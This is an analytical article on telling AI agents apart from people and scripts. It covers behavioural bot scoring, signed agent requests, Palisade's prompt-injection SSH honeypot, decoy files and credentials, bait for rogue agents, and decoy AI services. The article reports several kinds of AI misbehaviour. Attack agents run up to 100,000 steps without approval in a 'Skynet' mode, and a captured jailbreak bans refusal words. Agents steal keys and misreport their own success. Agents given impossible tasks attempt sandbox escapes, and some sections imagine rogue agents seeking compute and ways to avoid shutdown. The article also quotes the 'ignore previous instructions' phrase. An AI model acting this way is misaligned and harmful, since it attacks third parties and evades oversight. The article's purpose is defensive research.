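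Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, has begun to collect this kind of behavioural evidence on its customers' sites through a system called Precursor. It began releasing the system to all customers on July 13, 2026, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Customers choose whether to turn it on.

*Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes a small script that Cloudflare adds to pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, typing rhythm, changes of focus between parts of the page, and whether the page is visible, and sends these records back at regular intervals.

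Cloudflare's servers then check the records against one another. For example, key presses should occur only when a text field is selected, and pointer movement should be consistent with the time the page was visible. The servers also check for movement that a hand is unlikely to make, such as perfectly straight lines at a constant speed. They use the results to adjust the visitor's bot score, which estimates how likely the visitor is to be automated. The evidence accumulates throughout the session, so refreshing the page doesn't erase it.

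This makes evasion harder, since a program that can imitate a person for the few seconds of a login may be less convincing over ten minutes of browsing. Elmore and Wolters give no detection or false-positive rates, and the result for Cloudflare in *FP-Agent* dates from May, before Precursor's launch, so there is no public basis for judging how well Precursor works. A bot score also places visitors on a single scale from human to automated, so it may not help a site that wants to admit agents and block scripts.

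The method also requires closely observing people who have done nothing suspicious. Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor doesn't record which keys a visitor presses, and that Cloudflare doesn't tie the data to user accounts or lasting profiles. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots* nonetheless calls Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring in the browser.

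### Signed requests

An agent's operator can avoid much of this guesswork by identifying the agent openly. Web Bot Auth, one of the systems that Xu and Li discuss, does this with signed requests. The process has five steps:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and registers the public key under its name.
2. When the agent makes a request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of that request.
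3. The software sends the signature in a header. ChatGPT Agent, for example, sends one header with the signature and another that names the signer.
4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, finds the public key registered for that name and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone signed with a different private key or changed the signed parts of the request.
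5. The website decides what this operator's clients may do.

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request had the private key. If the signed parts include the website's name and an expiry time, a copied signature won't work on another site or after that time. A signature is much stronger evidence of the operator's identity than an IP address or a browser fingerprint, and it doesn't require the site to monitor the visitor's behaviour.

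A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is choosing the actions, because a script run by the operator, or by someone who has stolen the key, can sign with the same key. For example, an agent might log in, then start a script that downloads a thousand pages through the same signed connection. The signatures would all be valid, even though the script was requesting the pages.

A missing signature proves even less, because signing is voluntary and an agent trying to pass as a person will not sign. A signature also doesn't guarantee entry. Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent waiting even though it had signature headers.

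### False names in both directions

Companies have reported both kinds of impersonation on real websites. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes several cases from autumn 2026, using figures from Cequence, which sells bot detection and so has an interest in showing that simpler methods fail. The report includes no independent check of Cequence's labels.

An online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week from clients using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Cequence concluded that attackers were trying stolen username and password pairs in bulk. The number of false visits was about 1.5 times the total number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

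A site that trusted the name would have let the attack in as agent traffic. If the real agent signed all its requests, the site could have prevented this by rejecting any client that used the name without a valid signature. The pattern of visits was also strong evidence of abuse, because a shopping agent would normally look at some products and at least some of its users would have working passwords.

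The second case was the reverse. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a telecoms company's website began receiving a new stream of requests. Within three weeks the stream grew from about 100 a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The clients signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. They presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

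A browser update exposed them. The share of this traffic using the new version rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. A jump that fast happens when one operator updates a large group of cloud browsers at once.

The clue is that a group of visits changed together, so it would be weak evidence about a single visit. If customers updated at a steady pace over the two weeks, about 14% of them would have had the new version after 48 hours. A browser in the fleet would then have been about seven times as likely to have it as a customer's browser. By the end of the two weeks nearly everyone had it, and the ratio would have fallen to about 1. The site also needed some other way to group the visits before it could notice the shared change.

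The update is good evidence of central management, but a fleet of scripts would change versions in the same way. An agent is the likely explanation because of the launch the day before and the variety of tasks the clients performed, though it is unclear from the report whether the platform confirmed this. An agent that ran in each customer's own browser would have updated when that customer did and left no such trace.

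The telecoms company's detection system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let them continue under observation. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. In its separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. The sample includes only agents that Cequence recognised, and agents that pass as people may behave differently.

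## Honeypots that use hidden instructions, response times and decoy files

A website that tests for agents may drive away some customers with a strange request, but a honeypot has no customers, so its operator can show any text to a client and record the response. A connection alone doesn't show what kind of client has arrived, but the response lets the operator test for a language model directly instead of inferring one from software or speed.

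### Palisade's fake server

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer and type commands. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe an SSH honeypot they built at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They adapted Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a Linux computer. Cowrie lets an intruder log in, answers common commands with plausible output and records the session.

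The researchers then added prompt injections. A prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model takes it as an instruction. This can work on an attacking agent because the model may not distinguish the server's output from its operator's instructions. The test has five steps:

1. The client connects and receives a welcome banner. Below the usual lines is a message addressed to "LLM", which asks it to return the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task.
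2. If the client asks for the system's version with the ordinary command "uname", the output mentions a secret form of the command that needs a key, the name of the first US president.
3. A client that sends "cat8193 /Washington" passes the injection test. The command means nothing on a normal computer, so hardly anyone would send it by chance.
4. The honeypot then asks for a poem about the client's original purpose on the server, in the hope that the model will reveal its operator's instructions.
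5. The researchers compare the client's response times with a threshold of 1.7 seconds.

The injection test rules out nearly all scripts, because an ordinary attack script has no code to interpret the message or work out the president's name. People can read the message and may do what it says, so the honeypot uses the timing test to exclude them.

| Client | Sends the requested command? | Replies within 1.7 seconds? |
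|---|---|---|
| Script | Almost never | Usually |
| Person | Possibly, out of curiosity | Rarely |
| Person who pastes the output into a chatbot | Possibly | Rarely |
| AI agent that follows the injected text | Yes | Often |
| AI agent that ignores the injected text | No | Often |

Palisade calls a client that passes the injection test a potential agent, and one that passes both tests a confirmed agent.

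Before launching the honeypot, the researchers tried several kinds of injection on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A message written as an important note from the operator worked better than the familiar "ignore previous instructions". It was less effective at getting the agent to reveal its instructions than at getting it to follow a harmless request, so the honeypot sends the harmless request first.

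### Where the time threshold comes from

The 1.7-second threshold also comes from Palisade's own GPT-4o agents, which typically replied within that time. Human testers needed several seconds to read a message, understand it and type an answer. But most of the bots that attacked the public honeypot also replied within 1.7 seconds, so the timing test alone would label most scripts as agents.

The threshold may also be too strict for newer agents. It is based on one model in a few harnesses. A model that reasons at length before each action, or that its operator has slowed down, could easily take longer. It would then count as a potential agent but not a confirmed one, so a slow reply is only weak evidence of a person.

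In one session from the trial, the client followed the injected message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it didn't reveal its instructions. In another, the client also followed the message but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think the second client was probably a person who happened to comply. It could also have been a slow agent or a person consulting a chatbot, and the log isn't enough to tell which.

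Passing both tests isn't quite proof of an agent either. The expected command has been published, so anyone could write a script that sends it to every server and passes both tests without a model. The honeypot could prevent this by generating a new command and question for each session.

### From 8 potential agents to 14

For the trial, Reworr and Volkov ran the honeypot on ten IP addresses in various countries for about three months. They gave it domain names that suggested government or defence work and listed it on Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for internet-connected devices. Attackers use these search engines to find targets.

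The trial's results date from January 2025. Palisade Research kept the honeypot running afterwards and published its counts on a dashboard called *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) give a later count, from early 2026, in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks.

| Date of count | Attempts recorded | Passed the injection test | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
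| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | At least 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

By early 2026, then, about one attempt in 1.5 million had passed the injection test, and about one in 7 million had passed both.

These figures count attempts rather than attackers. By December 2025, a single address had made 156,368 attempts, and the ten busiest addresses accounted for about 5% of the total. The 14 attempts that passed the injection test came from only seven addresses. Three of those addresses made ten of the 14 attempts, and two of the three are nearly identical, so those two may belong to one operator. The three confirmed agents came from three different addresses, but one attacker can use several. The count therefore doesn't show what share of attackers use agents.

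Ten addresses are also a tiny sample of the internet; Amazon's honeypot network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors. A public SSH server with weak security mostly attracts bulk scanning, in which a script tries the same passwords everywhere. Attackers who choose their targets, as GTG-1002 did, have little reason to visit one. Cairn's agents received lists of university addresses, so they would have reached Palisade's honeypot only if those lists had included it.

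The count leaves out agents that ignore the injected text. 14 passes would represent about 140 visits by agents if one attacking agent in ten follows the message, or 28 if one in two does. Palisade's tests on its own GPT-4o agents give some idea of how often that model follows the message, but they don't show the rate for the unknown models and harnesses that attackers use.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but take the low numbers to suggest that autonomous hacking agents are not yet a significant force. The limits seem too serious for that conclusion. The honeypot could have recorded the same 14 passes even if agents were common in targeted intrusions but rare in password guessing.

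Even if all 14 passes were mistakes, the injection test would have wrongly flagged only about one attempt in 1.5 million. Few of the tests described so far can be shown to have a false-positive rate that low, and a detector needs one when agents are rare. So a pass is strong evidence that a model was involved, though a low number of passes is only weak evidence that agents are absent.

### *Cloak, Honey, Trap*: planting text for models to misread

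Palisade uses injected text only to identify agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) had already proposed a more active defence called Mantis, which deploys decoys and uses prompt injections to mislead an attacking agent. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, catalogued 15 techniques for hiding from, detecting or stopping agents, which they group into three strategies.

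| Strategy | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Hide valuable things or draw the agent away from them | A false log entry reporting that all known flaws have been fixed |
| Honey | Make the agent reveal itself | A password containing characters that people and models read differently |
| Trap | Delay or stop the agent | Three files that each direct the reader to the next, in a circle |

Only one of the 15 techniques requires a prompt injection. Most of the others plant false but plausible information. In one experiment, the researchers gave PentestGPT, a tool that uses a model to plan attacks, access to a file server with 250 enticingly named nested folders. It followed them to the bottom in all 20 trials. When the researchers tried files that led back to one another, GPT-4o detected the loop but kept going back to "double check".

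The Honey strategy is the most useful for telling clients apart. It can use characters that are invisible on a screen but that a model receives as part of the text. For example, a file might contain a page address that ends in "page_for", followed by invisible characters that spell "_LLM". A person who types the address from the screen requests the page ending in "page_for", while a model may request the one ending in "page_for_LLM". The server's log shows which address the client requested.

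Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the idea by hiding special characters in a password. A person viewed and copied it in a text editor, and four models read the same file. The researchers counted a detection when a model's password differed from the person's. Some characters led to detection of all four models. But the comparison didn't include a script, which would normally copy the characters exactly as stored. In the page-address example, a script might send the invisible characters where a model would write "_LLM" in ordinary letters. That could separate all three kinds of client, although a person who copied and pasted the address would look like the script.

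To measure the other techniques, the researchers wrote 249 deceptive messages and put each in 17 places where an attacker might look, such as file names and web pages. They tested these on three attack tools, each running on four models. The messages had their intended effect 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. For most techniques, the intended effect was only that the tool accepted the false information. That may help a defender slow an attack, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

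The researchers also tested the defence on 11 practice machines with deliberate security flaws. PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted messages. It never broke into a machine with the defence in place. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call this a 100% success rate, but PentestGPT also failed to break into four of the machines without the defence, so the result shows the defence's effect only on the other seven, which it broke into at least once.

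PentestGPT normally suggests commands for a person to run, so it may not behave like a fully autonomous agent. The researchers also didn't have people or scripts attack the machines. A false log entry might mislead a person too, so the results don't show that the defence works only on models.

Some proposed traps would counterattack the attacker's machine, but entering someone else's computer without permission may be illegal even for the victim of an attack.

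### Does prompt injection still work?

Developers train models to resist prompt injection because criminals use it against ordinary users' agents. Any progress they make also weakens Palisade's test.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues rewrote their deceptive messages as prompt injections, adding phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This usually made the messages less effective. The model or its provider often flagged the wording as manipulation and refused to continue. Injection helped with a few techniques, such as changing the agent's goals, but the researchers doubt that it is a reliable long-term strategy.

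An attacker can also add simple protections. The one technique that requires injection succeeded 74% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o. Marking outside text as untrusted reduced this to 68%, and reminding the model of its original task reduced it to 52%.

A stronger warning worked much better, but it also led models to reject many harmless inputs. When the researchers told PentestGPT about the deceptive techniques and instructed it to avoid them, the defence's success rate fell from 84% to 1%. With this warning, GPT-4o also rejected 94% of harmless inputs, so it could hardly have carried out an attack. The trade-off was less severe for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rejected 44% of harmless inputs and was fooled by 15% of the deceptive ones. A newer model that was better at telling the two kinds of input apart might avoid the traps while still accepting most harmless inputs.

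Those models date from 2024, and comparable tests of injection traps on 2026 models are hard to find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that most proposed ways to identify agents in honeypots lack testing against advanced agents that try to evade detection.

Palisade's honeypot recorded over 4 million more attempts between December 2025 and early 2026, but no new passes. At the earlier rate there would have been three or four. Passes tend to come in groups from one address, so their absence could easily be chance. If it isn't, either fewer agents visited or more of them ignored the hidden instructions, and the counts would look the same in both cases.

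Better resistance to injected instructions would lower the test's detection rate without raising its false-positive rate. A client that follows the injected text would still very probably involve a model, but ignoring the text would be even weaker evidence that a client does not. Researchers could measure the drop in detection by running current models in several harnesses against a private copy of the honeypot and recording how many follow the text. They would need to repeat this with each new generation of models. A defender could also use traps that need no injection, in which the client must complete a task to get what it came for.

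### Horizon3's test of decoy files

A decoy file, such as one named "passwords.txt", only has to look worth stealing and needs no hidden instruction. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of how often models choose such bait. In the study, 21 models fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

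The models answered a questionnaire rather than carrying out an attack. Each of the 174 questions showed material an intruder might find during reconnaissance, such as a list of files or a web server's response. Some lines were harmless, some contained real weaknesses and some were traps. Each model marked the lines it would attack and those it thought were traps. The study covers 10,962 answers, which works out to three per question for each model.

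hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that the models answered in a single turn, with a fixed prompt and no tools or memory. They couldn't try a password and learn from the result. The study also covers only reconnaissance, so it doesn't test how an agent would treat decoys after breaking in.

The human figure comes from an earlier study by Kahlhofer and colleagues, who created the questionnaire, Honeyquest, for people. That study had 47 participants, and Horizon3 did not test a new group of people alongside the models. The white paper calls the participants "human red-teamers", meaning professionals who attack systems to test them, but *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes them as a mix of professionals and players of hacking competitions. The material was similar, but the instructions, effort and time limits may have differed.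 The comparison is good evidence that models readily choose bait on this questionnaire, but weaker evidence that they do so twice as often as skilled people in general.

Models may also have scored higher partly because they marked more lines of every kind. They identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. A participant who marks everything will find every weakness and fall for every trap. The white paper doesn't give the share of harmless lines that models marked, which would help distinguish gullibility from a general readiness to attack. Marking an extra line in a questionnaire also carries no penalty, whereas a real intruder who falls for a trap may lose access.

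Prinos and colleagues also report that when a model's reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model went on to attack one 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and still fell for 73% of them. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two decoy lines and then attacked a third that it took to be genuine. It would be useful to know how many of the 73% were ordinary mistakes like this one, rather than cases where a model knowingly took the bait.

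Decoys were less successful at drawing models away from real targets. Traps made people 22% less likely to choose a real weakness but had no statistically significant effect on models, which could mark both traps and real weaknesses. This supports the white paper's advice to use decoys as alarms rather than distractions.

In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, calls well-placed deception the cheapest and most effective way to catch AI hackers, though he concedes that a capable attacker may recognise it. Horizon3 sells automated security testing, so it has a commercial interest in concern about AI attackers.

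### Decoys in live attacks

Some evidence from live attacks suggests that agents still take bait. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake pages and fake credentials in web applications with known flaws. Their system confirmed a client as an attacker if it opened a fake page, used a fake credential, or sent attack code to a part of the site that the defender had marked as risky. The system then sent that client to an isolated copy of the application.

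The two attackers tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that ran on a DeepSeek model in this test. Real intruders began using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with decoys and the copy |
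|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The first row is only a partly independent test, because Roh and colleagues had designed the defence on those tasks with that attacker in mind. The result in the second row is slightly weaker than it looks, because only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid.

The results also reflect the whole system, not just the decoys. In about half of the defended ARTEX runs, the attack worked but hit the copy. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, which is a more direct sign that it was deceived. In five of those cases, it correctly labelled a different item as a decoy. This fits the questionnaire finding that suspecting one decoy doesn't protect a model from another.

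Other live tests suggest that the effect depends on what the attacker expects. Cordeiro and colleagues found that AI attackers correctly identified 19% of honeypots unaided, but 97% when their prompt explained the signs. hrbrmstr describes an experiment by the security company Tracebit in which warning AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success. Knowing about decoys may therefore help an attacker avoid them or make it too cautious to attack real targets. It isn't yet clear what determines which happens.

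### Why a taken decoy doesn't identify an agent

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The defender stores a unique value somewhere an intruder might search and monitors for login attempts with it. Because the value exists nowhere else, its use also shows which file the intruder read. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an attacker can't test such a credential without triggering the alarm, which makes it harder to recognise than a fake server.

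As with other honeypots, the alarm is weak evidence of what kind of client set it off. If Horizon3's figures are right, a model is about 2.1 times as likely as a person to choose a given piece of bait (78.5 / 37). If one intruder in ten were an agent and the rest were people, an intruder that took the decoy would still have only about a 19% chance of being an agent.

In practice the ratio may be even closer to 1. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, even those who had been warned. Horizon3's study included no scripts, but scripts use decoys too. Malware that collects every password on a disk and tries each one will also try the fake ones, so planting more decoys wouldn't necessarily help.

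A defender can learn more about who set off a decoy credential's alarm by placing the credential in a file that also contains an injected instruction. A client that follows the instruction and uses the credential is probably using a model. The time between reading the file and trying the credential may help to rule out a person.

Decoy credentials can also catch a company's own agents. A coding assistant asked to repair a failed update might find the fake key while searching for a way to log in, and try it. The company already knows that this client is an agent, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the area where it has permission to work, so that an alarm shows when it has crossed the boundary. The company would need the agent's own records to find out whether an outsider had taken control of it, an employee had misused it, or it had exceeded its task without any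 malicious instruction.

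## Bait that only an AI agent is likely to want

A defender could offer bait that is valuable to an AI agent and nearly useless to anyone else, so that interest in it is evidence of an agent. A decoy password does little to identify an agent because people and scripts want passwords too. This approach selects clients by motive, unlike selection by ability, in which many clients may want the reward but few can complete the task that earns it.

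Here, an agent "wants" something if having it would help with the agent's task, whether or not the model has desires.

Bait can provide strong evidence even if few agents take it, as long as other visitors almost never do. Suppose 5% of the agents that find an offer accept it, compared with one in 100,000 other visitors. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. If some criminals also find the offer useful, raising acceptance among other visitors to one in 1,000, the ratio falls to 50, even though agents accept as often as before.

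### Honeypots for rogue agents

A proposal to set such bait for rogue agents appeared in an online discussion of AI safety when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model. A rogue agent pursues a goal without an operator's direction or against its operator's wishes. The proposal's author thought testing models was not enough to reveal whether one was already at large, and wanted an early-warning system on the open internet.

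The bait would be products and services for an agent that is starting out on its own. One example is a data centre that rents out computing power without checking who its customers are. This should appeal far more to an agent without an owner than to a company, which can show its registration, or a person, who can show a passport, because the agent has neither document.

The author suggested building the traps in layers. Obvious traps would catch unsophisticated agents, others would be harder to find, and the most elaborate might offer fictional services, such as molecular manufacturing on demand, that only a very capable agent could use. A public gauge would combine the results. Activity at the obvious traps alone would suggest that rogue agents were still at an early stage, while skilled probing of the hidden ones would be a much more serious warning. The author wanted to start recording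 a baseline while agents were rare, so that a later jump in the gauge, such as one a week after the release of a new open model, would stand out.

If an agent took the bait, the defender would quietly cut it off from the outside world and move it into a simulation, then shut it down only if it misbehaved there. The author lacked the resources to build any of this, so the argument for it depends on its premises.

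### Do people and firms really not want the bait?

Criminals need data centres that skip identity checks, but most firms don't. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes attackers who targeted cryptocurrency exchanges with real-time deepfakes to get past such checks. Such attackers would probably welcome a service that asks for no documents.

Free access to language models is no better as bait, because people also steal it to sell. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, dealt with several such thefts in 2026. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and underground shops called "LLM Mixers" resold the access, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions on honeypots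 between December 2025 and January 2026, part of an organised campaign that found exposed AI services, checked them and sold access.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment in which thieves used six rented machines to steal 53 decoy AWS credentials in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the machines tried the credential on the cheapest model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. hrbrmstr's site, ai.rud.is (2026), gives three likely reasons: to check a key before selling it, to use the model, or to find out what else the key opens. A simple script could steal and check the keys in all three cases, so an attempt to use a stolen AI key is weak evidence of an agent.

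A narrower offer might do better, such as a service that stores an agent's memory and restarts the agent whenever its owner shuts it down. This service would be hard to resell, but it would still attract researchers and curious people, especially if the press wrote about it. The defender could count only clients that completed a purchase, but that would also exclude agents that looked but didn't buy.

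### Would a self-directed agent seek it?

Computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different tasks might all seek them. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, because the agents took over outside computing power to use as a base. But they used it only to get test answers, as SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains.

They also took what they needed instead of renting it. An agent that can break into unsecured machines has little reason to rent from a suspiciously convenient data centre. The proposal acknowledges that the most dangerous agents may have far better ways to reach their goals.

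An agent might also take the bait while working for a legitimate owner. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports an observation by Eric Brandwine, an engineer at AWS, that agents used in defence try absurd things, such as breaking out of sandboxes or looking for more keys, when given an impossible task. If such an agent took the bait, the alarm would correctly indicate an agent but wrongly suggest that nobody was responsible for it.

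### Does public discussion teach models to avoid it?

Language models learn from text on the internet, so a public description of the bait may end up in the training data of the agents it is meant to catch. The author foresaw this but still thought publication worthwhile because it might lead more people to build honeypots. Early rogue agents would also learn that traps exist and waste resources trying to avoid them. Others in the discussion suggested announcing a honeypot without revealing what it offers or where it is, and using several levels of disguise so that an agent could never know what the best disguise looked like.

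These replies make a better case for deterrence than for detection. An agent that avoids every cheap data centre in case one is a trap loses the use of them, but the bait won't detect it.

The harm to detection probably depends on what the model has learned. The AI attackers that Cordeiro and colleagues tested recognised far more honeypots when their prompt explained the signs. But in Horizon3's questionnaire, models often took bait even after mentioning a suspected trap. Learning only that traps exist may therefore protect an agent much less than learning the details of a particular one, so keeping those details secret seems most important.

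### Decoys that pose as AI services

The nearest working examples are decoy AI services, which imitate the servers that programs use to reach a language model. Every harness needs a model, and exposed model servers are easy to find. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a count of 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, which requires no password on its usual port. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker who uses someone else's model gets free computing power and anonymity, and avoids the risk of a provider banning their account.

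An agent that uses a decoy as its model sends its own instructions to the defender:

1. The defender sets up a server that responds like Ollama and leaves it open to the internet.
2. A scanning program finds it and asks which models it has. The decoy returns a plausible list.
3. The attacker sets the harness to use the decoy's address for its model.
4. The harness sends the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, and the record of the work so far. It typically sends all of this with every request, because the model has no other way to know what the task is or what has happened.
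5. The decoy stores the request and returns a prewritten reply.

A decoy AI service therefore receives the information the model would have used to choose its actions. In most of the intrusions described earlier, investigators had to get such records from the attacker's side or the model provider.

How much the defender can conclude depends on the content of the request.

| What the decoy receives | What it suggests |
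|---|---|
| A request for the list of models | A scan, probably by a script |
| A short test message with a stolen key | Someone checking whether the key works |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | A harness that is ready to run an agent |
| Instructions, tool descriptions and results of earlier actions | An agent that is already at work |

Tool descriptions alone don't prove that an agent is running by itself. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 someone connected a desktop program for using language models to an exposed Ollama server. The program sent descriptions of 150 hacking tools from HexStrike AI, but a person may have been at the keyboard approving each step. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* records clearer evidence from another incident, in which the instructions told an attack agent called Strix to run for more than 2,000 steps against a French shopping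 site without asking permission.

### The agent instructions that Symantec captured

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured an agent's full set of instructions with a decoy AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* summarises the report that Symantec published on October 21. The decoy received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for model services, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for configuration files.

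One request came from a harness designed to use a working model. The request included about 74 tool descriptions, for tasks such as scanning the internet, attacking common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The instructions authorised up to 100,000 steps without human approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model was to keep finding new targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

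The request also contained a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The jailbreak described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work and banned words such as "illegal" and "I can't" from the model's code replies.

A day later, a request from a different address asked the model to decode a string. The string contained a script for installing mining software, apparently on servers that handle video from cameras. Symantec recorded the script but didn't run it.

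The capture is excellent evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but much weaker evidence of what the agent had achieved, because instructions to steal a database don't show that anyone stole one. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that the report doesn't give the number of attackers or victims.

The agent resembles the one described in the honeypot proposal in that each break-in could support the next, because it had tools for finding more leaked keys and open models. But people had written its goal, and the cryptocurrency was presumably for them.

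### Amazon's ARTEX records

Amazon obtained a longer record from agents running on ARTEX, the attack framework used in the test by Roh and colleagues. The agents contacted decoys in Amazon's MadPot network between October 3 and mid-November 2026, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Some decoys posed as services that provide access to language models, and Cybernews reports that the requests sent to them contained the agents' operating memory. Amazon could therefore read the agents' own accounts of what they had done.

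The largest campaign stole access to AI models. Agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted and tested the keys stored in them, and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to access the models they needed to find more keys. This probably helps explain why the decoys worked, since they seemed to offer the model access that the agents were looking for.

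Amazon couldn't independently verify every outcome in the records, and some of the hundreds of targets they name may never have been breached. An agent's account of its own success needs checking because it can be false, as Claude's claims to GTG-1002's operators sometimes were. The records are better evidence of the agents' methods and orders than of the damage they caused.

Those orders came from people. In ARTEX, an operator sets a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the work, and other agents carry it out. The operators in this campaign gave their agents a list of countries to work through in order, told them to prioritize large companies' sites over personal projects, and excluded targets in mainland China. The agents made many decisions themselves, but neither these records nor Symantec's capture shows an agent acting on its own behalf.

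A self-directed agent may also have less use for such a decoy than these operators did. If it switched to another model, that model would choose its actions. An agent trying to preserve its own goal might prefer computing power to run a copy of its current model, and use other models only for small jobs.

### A decoy that offers tools

A decoy can also pose as an MCP server, which offers agents tools rather than a model. People rarely use such servers directly, though scripts can. AWS described one case on December 3, 2026, in a study of MadPot's records. The decoy offered one tool for obtaining cloud credentials and another for running commands. The client requested the list of tools, read their descriptions, and 348 milliseconds later used the right tool to take the fake credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It also asked for a key to Bedrock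 and tried five ways to copy data out, changing its approach after each failure.

AWS infers from the attacker's speed and adaptation that it was an AI agent, and has better evidence for this than usual. AWS estimates that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools. According to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, the tools also had no public documentation, so a script's author couldn't have prepared for them in detail.

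A script could still have searched the descriptions for a word such as "credentials". The 348 milliseconds may be slight evidence against a model, because a large one would have had very little time to read the list and write a reply. The later changes of approach are harder to explain with a script. They came with the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, which might mean a model was reasoning at length or a person had stepped in. AWS claims only moderate confidence that the client was an autonomous agent, and the published details don't seem to justify more.

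### The cost of a decoy without a model

A decoy AI service is more convincing if it runs a real model, but the defender would then pay for the attacker's work and might even help with it. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, describe a decoy that imitates 14 AI services without running a model. They call this "deception without inference", where inference is the computation that produces a model's output.

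InferD chooses each reply from a prewritten set. It has 40 to 60 replies for requests that a model would answer with text, and varies small details such as the token count. It records any commands or tool calls it receives but never runs them. It doesn't need to contact other machines, so the operating system can block every new outgoing connection to prevent an attacker from using the decoy to attack anyone else.

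The price is that a careful client can recognise the decoy:

- It can't reason, so a question with a checkable answer exposes it.
- Its replies start to repeat once a client has sent enough requests.
- It responds in milliseconds, while a real model may need seconds.
- Details of its encrypted connection may differ from those of the real service.

A defender could fix the timing by adding delays, but no fixed set of replies can answer every question. An agent may also expose the decoy unintentionally. If its harness requests the next step of an attack and receives an unrelated sentence, the work stops. A decoy with fixed replies can therefore capture the first request, including all its instructions, but may not keep the agent long enough for the defender to learn how it responds to new obstacles.

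Hammouchi and Lenzini see some value in this weakness, because a client that tests whether the service can reason shows it is unusually sophisticated. The test doesn't prove that the client is an agent, though, since a reseller checking the quality of stolen access would have good reason to run the same test.

The researchers ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that searches a machine for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services. The program came in only two versions and followed a fixed sequence of steps, so it was a script. Nobody used the credentials the researchers planted, and no client made a series of tool calls, as an agent would.

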